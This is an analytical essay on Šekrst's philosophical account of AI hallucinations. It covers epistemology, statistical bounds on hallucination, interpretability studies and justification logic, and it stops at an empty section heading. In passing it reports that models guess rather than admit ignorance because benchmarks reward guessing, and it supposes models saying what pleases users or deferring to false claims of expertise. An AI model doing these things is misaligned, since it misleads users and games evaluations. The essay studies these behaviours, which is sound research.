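# Kristina Šekrst on AI hallucinations as unjustified untrue beliefs

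## What does Šekrst mean by calling AI hallucinations unjustified untrue beliefs?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Unjustified untrue "beliefs"*, Kristina Šekrst gives the example of a chatbot that dates the Mona Lisa to 1815, about three centuries too late. She argues that the word "hallucination" wrongly treats this kind of error as one of perception. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, but the chatbot has perceived nothing. Its answer is more like a false belief held without good reason. She therefore calls such errors unjustified untrue "beliefs", putting the last word in quotation marks.

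Šekrst is partly objecting to vocabulary, but the objection also has a practical consequence. If the fault lies in the reasons behind a claim, then those reasons should be checked, and the paper proposes doing so by ranking the web sources behind a model's statements.

Šekrst earned her doctorate in Zagreb with a thesis on the logic of evidential languages, whose grammar requires speakers to indicate how they learned what they report, such as by sight or hearsay. According to her PhilPeople profile, she also has more than a decade of experience in machine-learning research and engineering. She wrote the paper in December 2023, posted it on PhilArchive, an open archive for philosophy, and intended it for *Logic, Knowledge, and Tradition*, a Brill volume honouring the Croatian logician Srećko Kovač. A bookseller's page, IndiePubs' *Logic, Knowledge, and Tradition* (2026), dates the book to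 20 August 2026. The Institute of Philosophy in Zagreb's *Nove publikacije zaposlenikā* (2026), a list of new work by its staff, also records the book as published. Neither page has a full table of contents, so whether the printed book includes Šekrst's chapter is unconfirmed.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. The only work PhilArchive lists as citing the paper is Šekrst's own *Chinese Chat Room* (2024), where she returns to the same themes and explains several more fully. In *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2025), she asks whether people could mistake hallucinations for signs of an emerging intelligence.

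### Knowledge and two ways to miss it

Šekrst's title inverts the classical definition of knowledge as justified true belief. *The Epistemological AI Turn* (Krzanowski and Lipińska, 2026) gives the standard form of this definition, in which a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The truth condition rules out false beliefs, even confident ones, and the justification condition rules out lucky guesses. For example, someone who draws 1503 out of a hat and announces it as the date of the Mona Lisa may be right, but doesn't know it.

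In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job himself and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but hardly anyone would call it knowledge.

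Šekrst suggests that hallucinations offer a way into a Gettier-style problem for AI without such contrived stories. It is hard to see how, since a Gettier case is a true and justified belief that still falls short of knowledge, while a hallucination, by her own description, is typically neither true nor justified. A chatbot's correct answers would be better candidates, and VentureBeat's *Why AI is a know it all know nothing* does call those Gettier cases. But the same article holds that the process behind the answers has nothing to do with justification. If so, a correct answer is only a lucky guess. A real Gettier case would need grounds. An example would be a model that copies the right date from a normally dependable page on which the date is right only because two errors cancelled out.

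"Untrue" also does not fit everything called a hallucination. In *Chinese Chat Room*, Šekrst adopts a common division into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source content the model is working from, as when the source dates the Mona Lisa to 1503 and the output dates it to 1815. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement the source cannot confirm, such as her example that Leonardo really liked long walks. This statement would count as a hallucination even if it were true, because nothing in the source supports it. Both types lack support from the source, which favours her putting justification at the centre, but the "untrue" in her title is too strong for the extrinsic type.

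Other writers define these terms differently. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses "extrinsic" for outputs inconsistent with the training data or with reality. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, do much the same, and use "intrinsic" for outputs that contradict the user's prompt. Under these definitions, a true remark about Leonardo's walks need not be a hallucination, and the 1815 date, given in reply to a question with no document attached, is extrinsic. The distinction matters when reading published hallucination rates. The 3% rate that Šekrst quotes for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, comes from a leaderboard for document summaries. It measures departures from a given text and is a poor guide to how often the model makes false claims about the world.

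### Why "hallucination" is a misnomer

Šekrst argues that "hallucination" is the wrong word for language models' errors. In psychology, a hallucination is an experience that has the qualities of a real perception but occurs without an external stimulus. Language models do not perceive, so their errors cannot be errors of perception. She also worries that a word borrowed from human and animal minds suggests that the software has some intelligence and some awareness of its surroundings. She grants that people who write "ChatGPT believes" are probably speaking metaphorically, but thinks the metaphor still spreads misconceptions.

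Šekrst's premise that these errors are not perceptual is not very controversial. Kalai and colleagues concede in their opening lines that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience", but they keep using the word "hallucination". Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo of Aarhus University reject it. According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they find the term imprecise and potentially stigmatizing, and would prefer labels such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization". Both are names for bad reasoning, so their proposal, like Šekrst's, places the error in the grounds for a claim rather than in the senses.

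Šekrst's argument holds for chatbots that answer questions about paintings from text alone, but it is weaker for models that work with pictures. As she notes in the later article, the term "hallucination" came from computer vision, where it described adding detail to an image and nobody meant it as a diagnosis. A model that takes in a photograph and reports a dog that isn't in it has made an error about its input, which is at least a closer analogue of seeing what isn't there. She seems aware of this, since she writes that perceptual problems are "(still) not present" in AI, and the "still" allows that they could appear later.

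Šekrst puts "belief" in quotation marks because it is a mental word too. She says that a language model has no belief in the conventional sense, and she draws the comparison with human belief only "for the sake of this argument". In this comparison, a model's predictions stand in for beliefs, and the training data and training process serve as justification. A prediction is true if it matches the world. But she insists that people can give up a belief when they meet strong proof against it, whereas the fix for a model's hallucinations has so far been a newer and better model.

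A 2025 experiment shows why the caution is sensible. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong (the birthday is in autumn). If a person answered like that, nobody would say they believed any of the three. Whether models have beliefs in some other sense is a separate question, but "unjustified" describes these answers well.

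### What causes the errors

Šekrst traces hallucinations to data and training. Sources may be inaccurate, contradict each other, or cover a subject too thinly or with a bias. During training, a model can encode or decode text badly, or fit its examples too closely. *Chinese Chat Room* explains some of the mechanism. If the training examples pair a source text with a target text containing information that the source lacks, the model learns to produce statements that its source doesn't support. An encoder, which turns text into numbers, can pick up false correlations, and a decoder, which turns the numbers back into text, can draw on the wrong part of the encoder's output.

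Faulty inputs do cause errors. The commentary *New sources of inaccuracy* describes how Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, cited an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. But such cases are hard to fit into Šekrst's definition. She writes that if training data justify predictions, then hallucinations are predictions that the training data do not justify. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data would then have produced a justified untrue "belief", so the error would not fit the description in her title. Šekrst could avoid this problem by holding that only good sources justify predictions, which is more or less the purpose of her ranking of sources.

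The part of her account about training is brief, but it has held up well. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. This is partly because the model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than letter by letter, which is a fairly literal encoding problem. A related model that spells the word out before answering counts correctly.

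Šekrst's two causes don't cover the main result of the 2025 paper. Kalai and colleagues, three at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, prove that a model can be expected to produce errors even if its training data contain none and its training goes as intended. Their result concerns base models, which have learned to predict text from a large corpus but have not yet been trained further to become assistants.

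The proof compares writing with a yes-or-no test. Take a fifty-fifty mix of valid statements from the training distribution and randomly chosen plausible errors, and ask which are which. Any language model can act as the judge, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the yes-or-no test) − |V|/|E| − δ

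where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the real frequencies at that threshold. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ is usually small as well: if it were not, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, and ordinary training finds improvements of that kind. So wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, the model will generate errors.

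Birthdays are the extreme case, because no pattern links a name to a date, so a model can't work out a birthday that was missing from its training data. To estimate how often this will happen, the authors use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be one that hasn't appeared at all. For example, a birdwatcher whose notebook is full of species seen only once should expect to see more new ones. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

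That round figure is the limit for a very large corpus. With s for the share of once-only facts and N for the number of training examples, the theorem for birthdays reads, with probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 20% and δ = 0, a hundred million examples give a floor of about 18%, and one million give less than 8%. An earlier form of the result appeared in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which came out a month before Šekrst wrote and which she doesn't cite. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2023 bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, though Kalai and Vempala's second version avoids this with an extra assumption.

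Kalai and colleagues' result gives "unjustified" a more exact meaning than Šekrst gave it, since a model that supplies a birthday absent from its corpus has no grounds for that date. The result also counts against one remedy she considers, labeling training data by trustworthiness, because a base model would still make up the missing birthdays even if every statement in its corpus had the top label. The remedy she settles on, checking answers against outside sources, does address the lack of grounds. But Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis extends to models that search and retrieve, so checking does not guarantee a correct answer.

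They argue that hallucinations persist through the later stages of training for a different reason. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalizing errors accordingly. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise a model's expected score only if it is right more than nine times in ten.

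None of this makes hallucination inevitable. The authors point out that a system would never hallucinate if it had a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. How often current models hallucinate depends on the test. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes even the most sophisticated models as routinely producing false information, while Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own biography and found that several, including the GPT-5 family, made nothing up. One professor's biography is a narrow test, but the result shows that a model can decline to fill a gap in its knowledge.

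Philosophers have also looked for a cause of hallucinations that changes in scoring would not remove. Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that current models have no internal representation of propositions, the things that are true or false, so truth cannot constrain what they generate. That would be a harder problem for Šekrst than any of the statistics. A belief is an attitude to a proposition, so if a model represents no propositions, its predictions lack what they would need to be comparable to beliefs.

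## Can a language model's outputs count as beliefs, and can they be justified?

Šekrst compares language models' predictions to beliefs but doesn't claim that the models literally believe things. If she did, Mácha's objection would defeat her account. She thinks that models lack internal states, which makes it hard to speak of a model revising a belief. Her comparison also shifts slightly. She first treats the training data and the training process together as justification, but her definition of a hallucination mentions only the data.

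Šekrst's argument works only if justification depends on whether the data support the particular claim, without counting the training process as part of the justification. Every answer a model gives comes from the same data and the same training. If the two together were the justification, 1503 and 1815 would be equally justified as dates for the Mona Lisa, and we could not use the term "unjustified" to distinguish them.

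Šekrst says an epistemologist might object that nobody can be certain the process is reliable. She also notes that the process is opaque, so a model can reach a conclusion without showing any grounds for it. This opacity is a bigger problem than she allows, because someone has to find out which data are behind a claim before calling it unjustified. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, list some ways to try this, such as tracing an output back to influential training examples, having the model write out its reasoning, or having it cite sources. They concede that nobody has settled which of these are valid.

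### Truth and support are separate questions

"Unjustified" and "untrue" are independent conditions, so there are four possible cases.

| | The training data support the claim | The training data do not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The Mona Lisa dates from about 1503 | A lucky guess at an obscure person's birthday |
| **False** | People use only 10% of their brains | The Mona Lisa dates from 1815 |

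Only the 1815 date fits the description in Šekrst's title. The claim about the brain is a popular myth, and Mácha cites evidence that it appears in print much more often than the correct statement. A model that only learned what people write would have better support for the falsehood than for the truth. Mácha grants that human correction after the main training can remove the most blatant falsehoods, but it is unlikely to reach every minor one. So the myth is one of the learned falsehoods that Šekrst's definition does not cover.

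If only good sources counted as justification, the myth would again fit her title's description of an unjustified untrue "belief", but some true claims would become unjustified too. Suppose a model learned the correct fix for a rare printer fault from one anonymous forum post. Its answer would then be an unjustified true "belief", like the guessed birthday.

Extrinsic hallucinations that happen to be true also belong in that cell. "Unjustified 'beliefs', usually untrue" would be a more accurate though clumsier title, and the change would not weaken Šekrst's argument, because her remedy is to check the grounds for a claim.

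Fierro and colleagues propose that a model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. Šekrst points out that models also produce hallucinated outputs because those outputs have high probability, so confidence can't serve as justification. But a model that gives a different birthday each time it is asked may not have much more confidence in any one date than in the others, in which case its answers are unsupported but aren't beliefs even in this weak sense.

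Under a stricter definition, a belief must be consistent with the believer's other beliefs. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3, a model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. By this definition, Llama-3 did not believe its correct answer. But if knowledge is only justified true belief, the answer counts as knowledge, because the step-by-step explanation Llama-3 gave was sound.

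The same researchers asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether language models currently know anything. Among the philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. More thought that models could know things in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. Part of the disagreement seems to come from different definitions of knowledge.

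### Reliability as justification

In *Chinese Chat Room*, Šekrst applies reliabilism to the process that produces an answer. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. She does not endorse the theory, but it suits her comparison because it requires the process to be only fairly reliable, not infallible.

Her evidence that models might qualify is thin. She cites a leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo was factually consistent 97.5% of the time, while other models hallucinated in 10–20% of cases. This again measures faithfulness to a document, and she admits that it doesn't correspond to the real state of things. She also cites OpenAI's report that an early GPT-4 scored 19% higher than GPT-3 at avoiding false statements about the world, but that doesn't show how often the model is right. She concludes, with suitable caution, that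 models "in general" can count as reliable only with techniques that mitigate hallucination, such as looking facts up in an outside source.

It is hard to say whether a belief-forming process is reliable in general, because the process can be described broadly or narrowly and the verdict depends on the description. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Šekrst takes an example from Goldman and Beddor, in which Smith looks out of his house and comes to believe that there is a maple tree outside. The process could be described as vision, seeing a tree, or seeing a maple outdoors, and any choice looks arbitrary.

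Šekrst doesn't claim to solve the problem, but she suggests borrowing from the philosopher Jack Lyons, who treats a process as an algorithm together with the parameters that affect how well it works. For human vision, one parameter is the lighting. For a language model, she proposes temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. A higher temperature gives more varied text and more hallucinations. The process to judge would then be something like talking about maples with a particular knowledge base and settings.

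Temperature is a reasonable parameter but probably not the most important one. Mácha observes that setting it to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, makes the model rigid and overconfident, and that a little randomness usually gives better factual results. The subject of the question can matter far more. A model might correctly answer 98 of 100 questions about capital cities but only 2 of 100 about obscure birthdays. It would then be right half the time on factual questions overall, but almost never on birthdays. Narrowing the description further doesn't help, because for one exact question at temperature zero the model is right either every time or never, and justification becomes the same thing as truth.

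Reliabilism also creates a problem for the title of Šekrst's earlier paper, because it allows justified beliefs to be false. A person with good eyesight who mistakes a wax apple for a real one has a justified false belief. If a model with a search tool counts as reliable overall, then its remaining errors are justified untrue "beliefs". Šekrst could avoid this by judging the reliability of a narrower process, such as supplying a birthday found in neither the data nor the search results. That process is plainly unreliable, but she would need a principled reason to choose it over the broader one, which is the generality problem again.

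### Could the quotation marks come off?

Other philosophers have asked whether models have real beliefs. They were not replying to Šekrst, though Mácha briefly mentions a forthcoming work of hers. Šekrst notes that two of their papers, Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) and Piedrahita and Carter's *Can AI Believe?* (2024), discussed similar issues after she had submitted *Chinese Chat Room*.

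Whether a language model's outputs can count as beliefs depends largely on what a belief is. On one influential view, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. For example, someone who wants to stay dry and believes it is raining takes an umbrella. This definition doesn't mention consciousness or brains. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews a range of theories, some of which require much more internal structure, and concludes that almost all of them suggest that language agents can have beliefs. These agents are systems that use a language model to plan and act, so the conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot answering one question.

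Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. In the 2026 version of their paper, they argue that models do represent the world internally, but they leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that belief requires. The best evidence for such dispositions is that coding agents now break a goal into parts, write and test code, and change course when a plan fails. But the user supplies the goal, the agents usually start each session with no memory of the last, and a small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs.

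They offer two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it by saying things it doesn't believe. Neither reply works well for hallucinations. If a model gives three wrong birthdays in three conversations, the first reply implies three short-lived agents, each with its own unjustified belief. The second makes the errors something like lies, which requires the model to register in some way that it doesn't know the date.

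Goldstein and Levinstein have a good answer to Šekrst's point about revising beliefs. They consider an argument from the philosopher Grace Helton that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence. A model whose parameters are fixed after training would seem to fail this test, but it can still learn from its prompt and take a correction into account for the rest of the conversation. Šekrst describes chatbots doing this in *Chinese Chat Room*, and calls it a certain type of belief revision. Part of her complaint in the earlier paper was that models give way too easily, for example to a user who falsely claims to be an expert, but this is a fault in how models revise their beliefs and presupposes that they can.

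Piedrahita and Carter's article is a commentary on another paper, *Can AI Know?*. In *Believing Bots* (2024), Cangelosi replies to their commentary and defends the view that AI systems can have dispositional beliefs rather than mere dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds without thinking about it, as someone asleep still believes that Paris is in France. A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief when the question comes up. The distinction fits hallucinations rather well, since a model that makes up a birthday on request seems to have had no belief about it beforehand.

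Krzanowski and Lipińska would reject even Šekrst's analogy. They hold that belief is a mental state and that machines have no mental states, so talk of machine belief is a category mistake. They also deny that models have justification, because a written-out chain of reasoning describes how an answer came about without showing that it is correct. They say models have only "knowledgeS", their word for simulated knowledge made of statistical patterns in text. Their argument about belief is quick, and anyone who accepts the definition in terms of dispositions will reject the premise that belief is a mental state. But they also ask what anyone would gain by redefining belief and justification for machines, which is a fair question for Šekrst. Her best answer is that the analogy leads people to look at the sources behind a claim, which they can check whether or not the model believes anything.

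In their 2024 article *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer the term "bullshit", which they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. For Frankfurt, a bullshitter speaks without concern for the truth, unlike a liar, who has to care what the truth is in order to hide it. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* reports that many philosophers now describe AI outputs this way. Mácha accepts the resemblance but objects that a model has no concept of truth to disregard, whereas a bullshitter understands the difference between true and false and could respect it.

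The term "bullshit" is too broad for Šekrst's purposes. If a model is indifferent to truth, its answer is bullshit whether it gives the right date for the Mona Lisa or the wrong one. That may accurately describe how models work, but it gives a user no reason to trust one answer over another. Šekrst's vocabulary can distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones.

### Evidence from inside the models

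Several of these disputes depend on what happens inside a model, which researchers have begun to study. A common tool is the probe, a small separate program used to predict some fact from a model's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes predicted from the model's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activity representing a square, the model's next moves changed to fit the altered board, so the model was using this information to choose its moves.

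Taken literally, then, Šekrst's remark about the absence of internal states is wrong. The Othello result is also a problem for Mácha, since "this square is black" can be true or false. But he can point to evidence from models of ordinary language, where facts seem to be linked. In one experiment he cites, correcting a model's error about the capital of Namibia made it less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. This suggests that the model doesn't store each fact separately, though it may still represent them.

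It is much less clear whether models keep track of truth in general. Some researchers report that models internally distinguish true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that such studies are flawed. They have also proposed conditions for calling an internal state a belief, which Krzanowski and Lipińska summarize. The state should be accurate, logically coherent and consistent across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. A probe that sorts true sentences from false ones meets at most the first condition. In the 2026 paper, Goldstein and Levinstein still call the evidence on whether models track truth inconclusive.

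There is better evidence that models track familiarity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, handles questions about people. They found internal features, or patterns of activity, that are on by default and lead the model to say it can't answer. Other features respond to familiar names and switch these off. When a name is made up, the default features stay on and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for a made-up person, the model invented an answer.

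This partly explains some hallucinations. It also weakens the claim that models are wholly indifferent to what they know, and lends some support to the idea that a model can register its own ignorance. In *The Illusion Engine*, a January 2026 blog post introducing her book of the same name, Šekrst says that interpretability researchers can partly decode such networks but that the causal picture remains opaque. That is fair as a general verdict, but for this mechanism the researchers did change the cause and observe the effect.

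In the same post she speculates that hallucinations might be a first glimpse of "synthetic imagination", in which a system tries to reconcile "incomplete internal states" with the demand for coherent output. This idea assumes internal states that she denied in her earlier paper, and it fits the Anthropic findings better than that paper does.

The Anthropic study also describes a case close to her original idea of an unjustified "belief". When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. It probably recognized his name, which switched off its default refusal, but could not recall any of his papers. Recognizing an author's name is not evidence that he wrote a particular paper.

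## How does justification logic represent reasons, and can it express a hallucination?

Justification logic pairs each reason with the claim it supports, using formulas of the form t:F, read "t is a justification for F". If F is "Abraham Lincoln was tall", for example, t might be a photograph of him standing next to other people.

Ordinary epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, covers the belief and truth parts of the classical definition of knowledge but leaves out justification. It uses an operator, often written □, where □F means "the person knows that F" or, in weaker versions, "the person believes that F". On the standard account, someone knows that Lincoln was tall if he was tall in every situation compatible with what they know. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) points out, hardly anyone asked "how do you know?" would answer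 like that. They would mention a book or a photograph.

The idea of writing the reason into the formula came from mathematics, where the reason for a claim is a proof. In a 1938 lecture in Vienna, Kurt Gödel suggested using formulas that mean "t is a proof of F". The lecture wasn't published until 1995, and by then the logician Sergei Artemov had independently developed such a system, the Logic of Proofs. Artemov, Melvin Fitting and others later extended it to everyday evidence. Artemov and Fitting's 2019 book *Justification Logic* presents it as a way of tracking the evidence for statements.

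### The axioms

Šekrst discusses five principles.

| Axiom | Formula | Everyday reading |
|---|---|---|
| Application | s:(F → G) → (t:F → [s·t]:G) | The rules say late entries are void and the postmark shows this entry was late, so together they are a reason to think it void |
| Sum | s:F → [s+t]:F and t:F → [s+t]:F | If one volume of an encyclopedia supports a claim, so does the whole set |
| Factivity | t:F → F | Anything with a proof is true |
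| Positive introspection | t:F → !t:(t:F) | A referee can certify that a proof really proves its theorem |
| Negative introspection | ¬t:F → ?t:(¬t:F) | A referee can certify that a supposed proof fails |

Only Application and Sum belong to the basic logic, and the other three are optional. The basic logic proves no formula of the form t:F by itself. Someone has to supply the reasons as premises. The axioms govern how to combine those reasons, but don't specify what makes t a good reason for F.

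Negative introspection is a strong axiom because the certificate ?t depends only on t, so it has to cover every claim that t fails to support. Šekrst notes that this is impossible for mathematical proofs, since a single proof would have to establish infinitely many statements. She is less careful when she takes the axiom to mean that in asserting that something is not true, we have found an improper justification or none at all. ¬t:F means only that t does not justify F, and F may still be true. For example, a railway timetable does not justify dating the Mona Lisa to about 1503, but that date is correct.

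### One claim, two reasons

The Red Barn example, which goes back to the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke, shows why the extra notation is useful. A driver passes through an area that, unknown to her, is full of papier-mâché barns. She sees a real barn and believes it is one, but most people would say she doesn't know it, since she could easily have been looking at a fake. If none of the fakes are red and she notices that this barn is red, she seems to know that it is a red barn. But a red barn is a barn, so she appears both to know and not to know that there is a barn in front of her.

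With only □ to work with, this looks like a failure of the principle that people know what follows from what they know. Justification logic avoids the problem by naming the reasons. Let B be "that is a barn" and R "that is red". Let u be the driver's impression of a barn, v her impression of a red barn, and a the reason for a truth of logic. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy runs as follows:

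1. u:B (premise)
2. v:(B ∧ R) (premise)
3. a:(B ∧ R → B) (premise)
4. a:(B ∧ R → B) → (v:(B ∧ R) → [a·v]:B) (Application)
5. v:(B ∧ R) → [a·v]:B (from 3 and 4)
6. [a·v]:B (from 2 and 5)

The driver has two reasons to believe there is a barn. Reason a·v gives her knowledge, while reason u still gives her only belief. The formulas distinguish the two reasons but don't show which is the good one, so we have to get that from the story.

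A true belief can rest on a bad reason. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, a man correctly believes that the late Prime Minister's name began with B, but he is thinking of Balfour, and the Prime Minister was Campbell-Bannerman. Let w be his wrong reason and r the right one. Factivity for the wrong reason would be w:B → B. Once r has established B, this formula follows trivially, since a conditional with a true conclusion is always true. Removing r:B from the premises exposes the bad reason, because w:B → B then no longer follows. Similarly, a chatbot's correct date for the Mona Lisa doesn't show that it had good grounds for it.

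### What Šekrst takes from the logic

Šekrst's interest in labeled reasons comes partly from her earlier work on evidential languages. In Tuyuca, spoken in Colombia and Brazil, a speaker who reports that someone played soccer has to choose a verb ending that gives the source of the information. *Apé-wi* means that the speaker saw him play, *apé-ti* that the speaker heard it but didn't see it, and *apé-yi* that the speaker infers it from traces, such as footprints in the grass. Two other endings mark a report from someone else and an assumption based on the player's habits. In justification logic, these are five different terms attached to the same F. Šekrst thinks everyone will agree that seeing the game is a stronger justification than hearing about it from someone else, and she wants a similar distinction for the sources behind a model's claims.

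Šekrst rejects Factivity for such sources. If t is a social media post, then t:F → F makes every claim in the post true. This objection assumes a loose reading of t:F, on which a source justifies every claim it contains. On a stricter reading, an unreliable post would not be a justification, and Factivity would do no harm. But then nobody could establish t:F without first checking that F was true, which defeats the purpose of checking sources. So Šekrst is right to prefer the loose reading and give up the axiom. She could also have kept it for selected sources, as the Russell example does by assuming r:B → B for the right reason only, though few websites are reliable enough for that.

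Šekrst also doesn't think that having many justifications for a claim makes it true, since models train on large amounts of fake news and common misconceptions. This fits basic justification logic, where, without Factivity, F doesn't follow from any number of formulas of the form t:F.

Šekrst also considers using a model's confidence as a degree of justification. She objects that confidence measures the output and not the reliability of the inputs. She also objects that hallucinated outputs have high probability too, but this does not always hold. When a model guesses a birthday, the most likely of the 365 dates may have a probability of only 2%, which would be a useful warning. But high confidence is no reason to believe a claim, since a model that has absorbed the myth about the brain may be very confident of it.

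### Writing down a hallucination

Šekrst's title suggests a formula with three parts: the model "believes" F, it has no justification for F, and F is false. She doesn't write this formula, and writing it is surprisingly hard.

Let F be "the Mona Lisa dates from 1815". The formula t:F ∧ ¬F describes a justified untrue belief, like the myth about the brain, rather than a hallucination. It is consistent only without Factivity, which gives Šekrst another reason to drop the axiom. Changing it to ¬t:F ∧ ¬F removes the belief along with the justification. The new formula is true of the chatbot's date of 1815, but also of any false date that nobody has ever suggested.

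The basic language has no separate symbol for belief. In the Red Barn example, u:B means "I believe B for reason u", which combines the belief and the reason in one formula. In Fitting's models for the logic, t:F is true if F holds in every situation the person considers possible and t is relevant evidence for F, though t need not prove it. If either condition fails, ¬t:F is true. So ¬t:F doesn't distinguish a person who doesn't believe F from a person who believes it, but not because of t.

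Perhaps a hallucination always has a reason, but a bad one. In the Karpathy case, the reason k would be that the model recognized his name, giving the formula k:F ∧ ¬F. This fits what the Anthropic researchers found, but it gives the hallucination the same form as the myth, and nothing in the basic language marks k as a bad reason. *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* (Artemov, 2017) introduces models that separate the justifications a person accepts from those that produce knowledge. In these models, a hallucination could be a false claim with an accepted justification that doesn't produce knowledge, but so could an honest mistake based on good evidence, such as taking a wax apple for a real one.

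The logic also lacks a way to say "no reason at all", because ¬t:F is about only one reason. For a fixed list of sources, Sum partly solves this. If the pool t₁+…+tₙ doesn't justify F, then no source in it does, so ¬[t₁+…+tₙ]:F excludes them all. It doesn't exclude reasons that combine sources. Suppose one page says that the Mona Lisa dates from the year of Waterloo and another says that the battle took place in 1815. Neither page alone supports dating the painting to 1815, but Application combines them into a reason that does. Such combinations can be combined further without end, so a finite formula can't list them all.

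Logicians usually get around this by adding a few words outside the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does so for zero-knowledge proofs, in which someone proves that they know a password without revealing it. It gives a formula for what the other party fails to learn and adds "for any term t".

No other formula of the basic language would avoid the need for those words. Fitting also defined a narrower class of models, called fully explanatory, in which every claim a person believes has some justification. As long as the logic supplies justifications for its own axioms, the same formulas are valid in these models as in the wider class. Suppose a formula H meant "the person believes F for no reason". H would be true in some models of the wider class but false in every fully explanatory one, so ¬H would be valid only in the narrower class. But the two classes have the same valid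 formulas, so there is no such H.

Richer languages supply some of what is missing. Artemov and Elena Nogina's *Introducing justification into epistemic logic* (2005) combines justification terms with the □ of epistemic logic, and their best-known system links the two by the axiom t:F → □F. The formula □F ∧ ¬t:F ∧ ¬F would then mean that the person believes F, but not for reason t, and F is false. But □ in this system stands for knowledge and obeys □F → F, so the formula is a contradiction. A logic of hallucination would have to drop Factivity for □ as well as for the terms. This only requires removing the condition that the actual situation in a model be among those the person considers possible.

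Even then, □ is a poor fit for language models, because it commits a believer to everything that follows from their beliefs. If □ described Llama-3's beliefs, the model's contradictory answers about platypuses would commit it to every statement. An operator meaning only "the model states that F", without this commitment, would work better and would also avoid the question of whether models have beliefs.

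Saying that a belief has no reason at all requires a quantifier over reasons, which Fitting added in 2008. In his system, this can be written as ¬∃x(x:F), or "there is no x that justifies F". But the system extends the Logic of Proofs, so it includes Factivity. Fitting also showed that □F can be translated into it as "there is a justification for F". Under that translation, believing something for no reason is impossible by definition. Yavorskaya and Popova (2025), in *On Semantics of First-Order Justification Logic with Binding Modalities*, combine □, justification terms and quantifiers in one system, but their quantifiers range over individuals, such as paintings or people, not reasons.

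The formula that matches Šekrst's title would be

□F ∧ ¬∃x(x:F) ∧ ¬F

with □ read as belief or assertion. It needs a □ that allows for falsehood, a quantifier over reasons, and no rule that turns every belief into a belief with a reason. Neither Artemov and Nogina's system nor Fitting's has all of these, though there is no obvious obstacle to building a logic that does. Deleting ¬F would extend the formula to extrinsic hallucinations that happen to be true.

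### Logics that grade reasons

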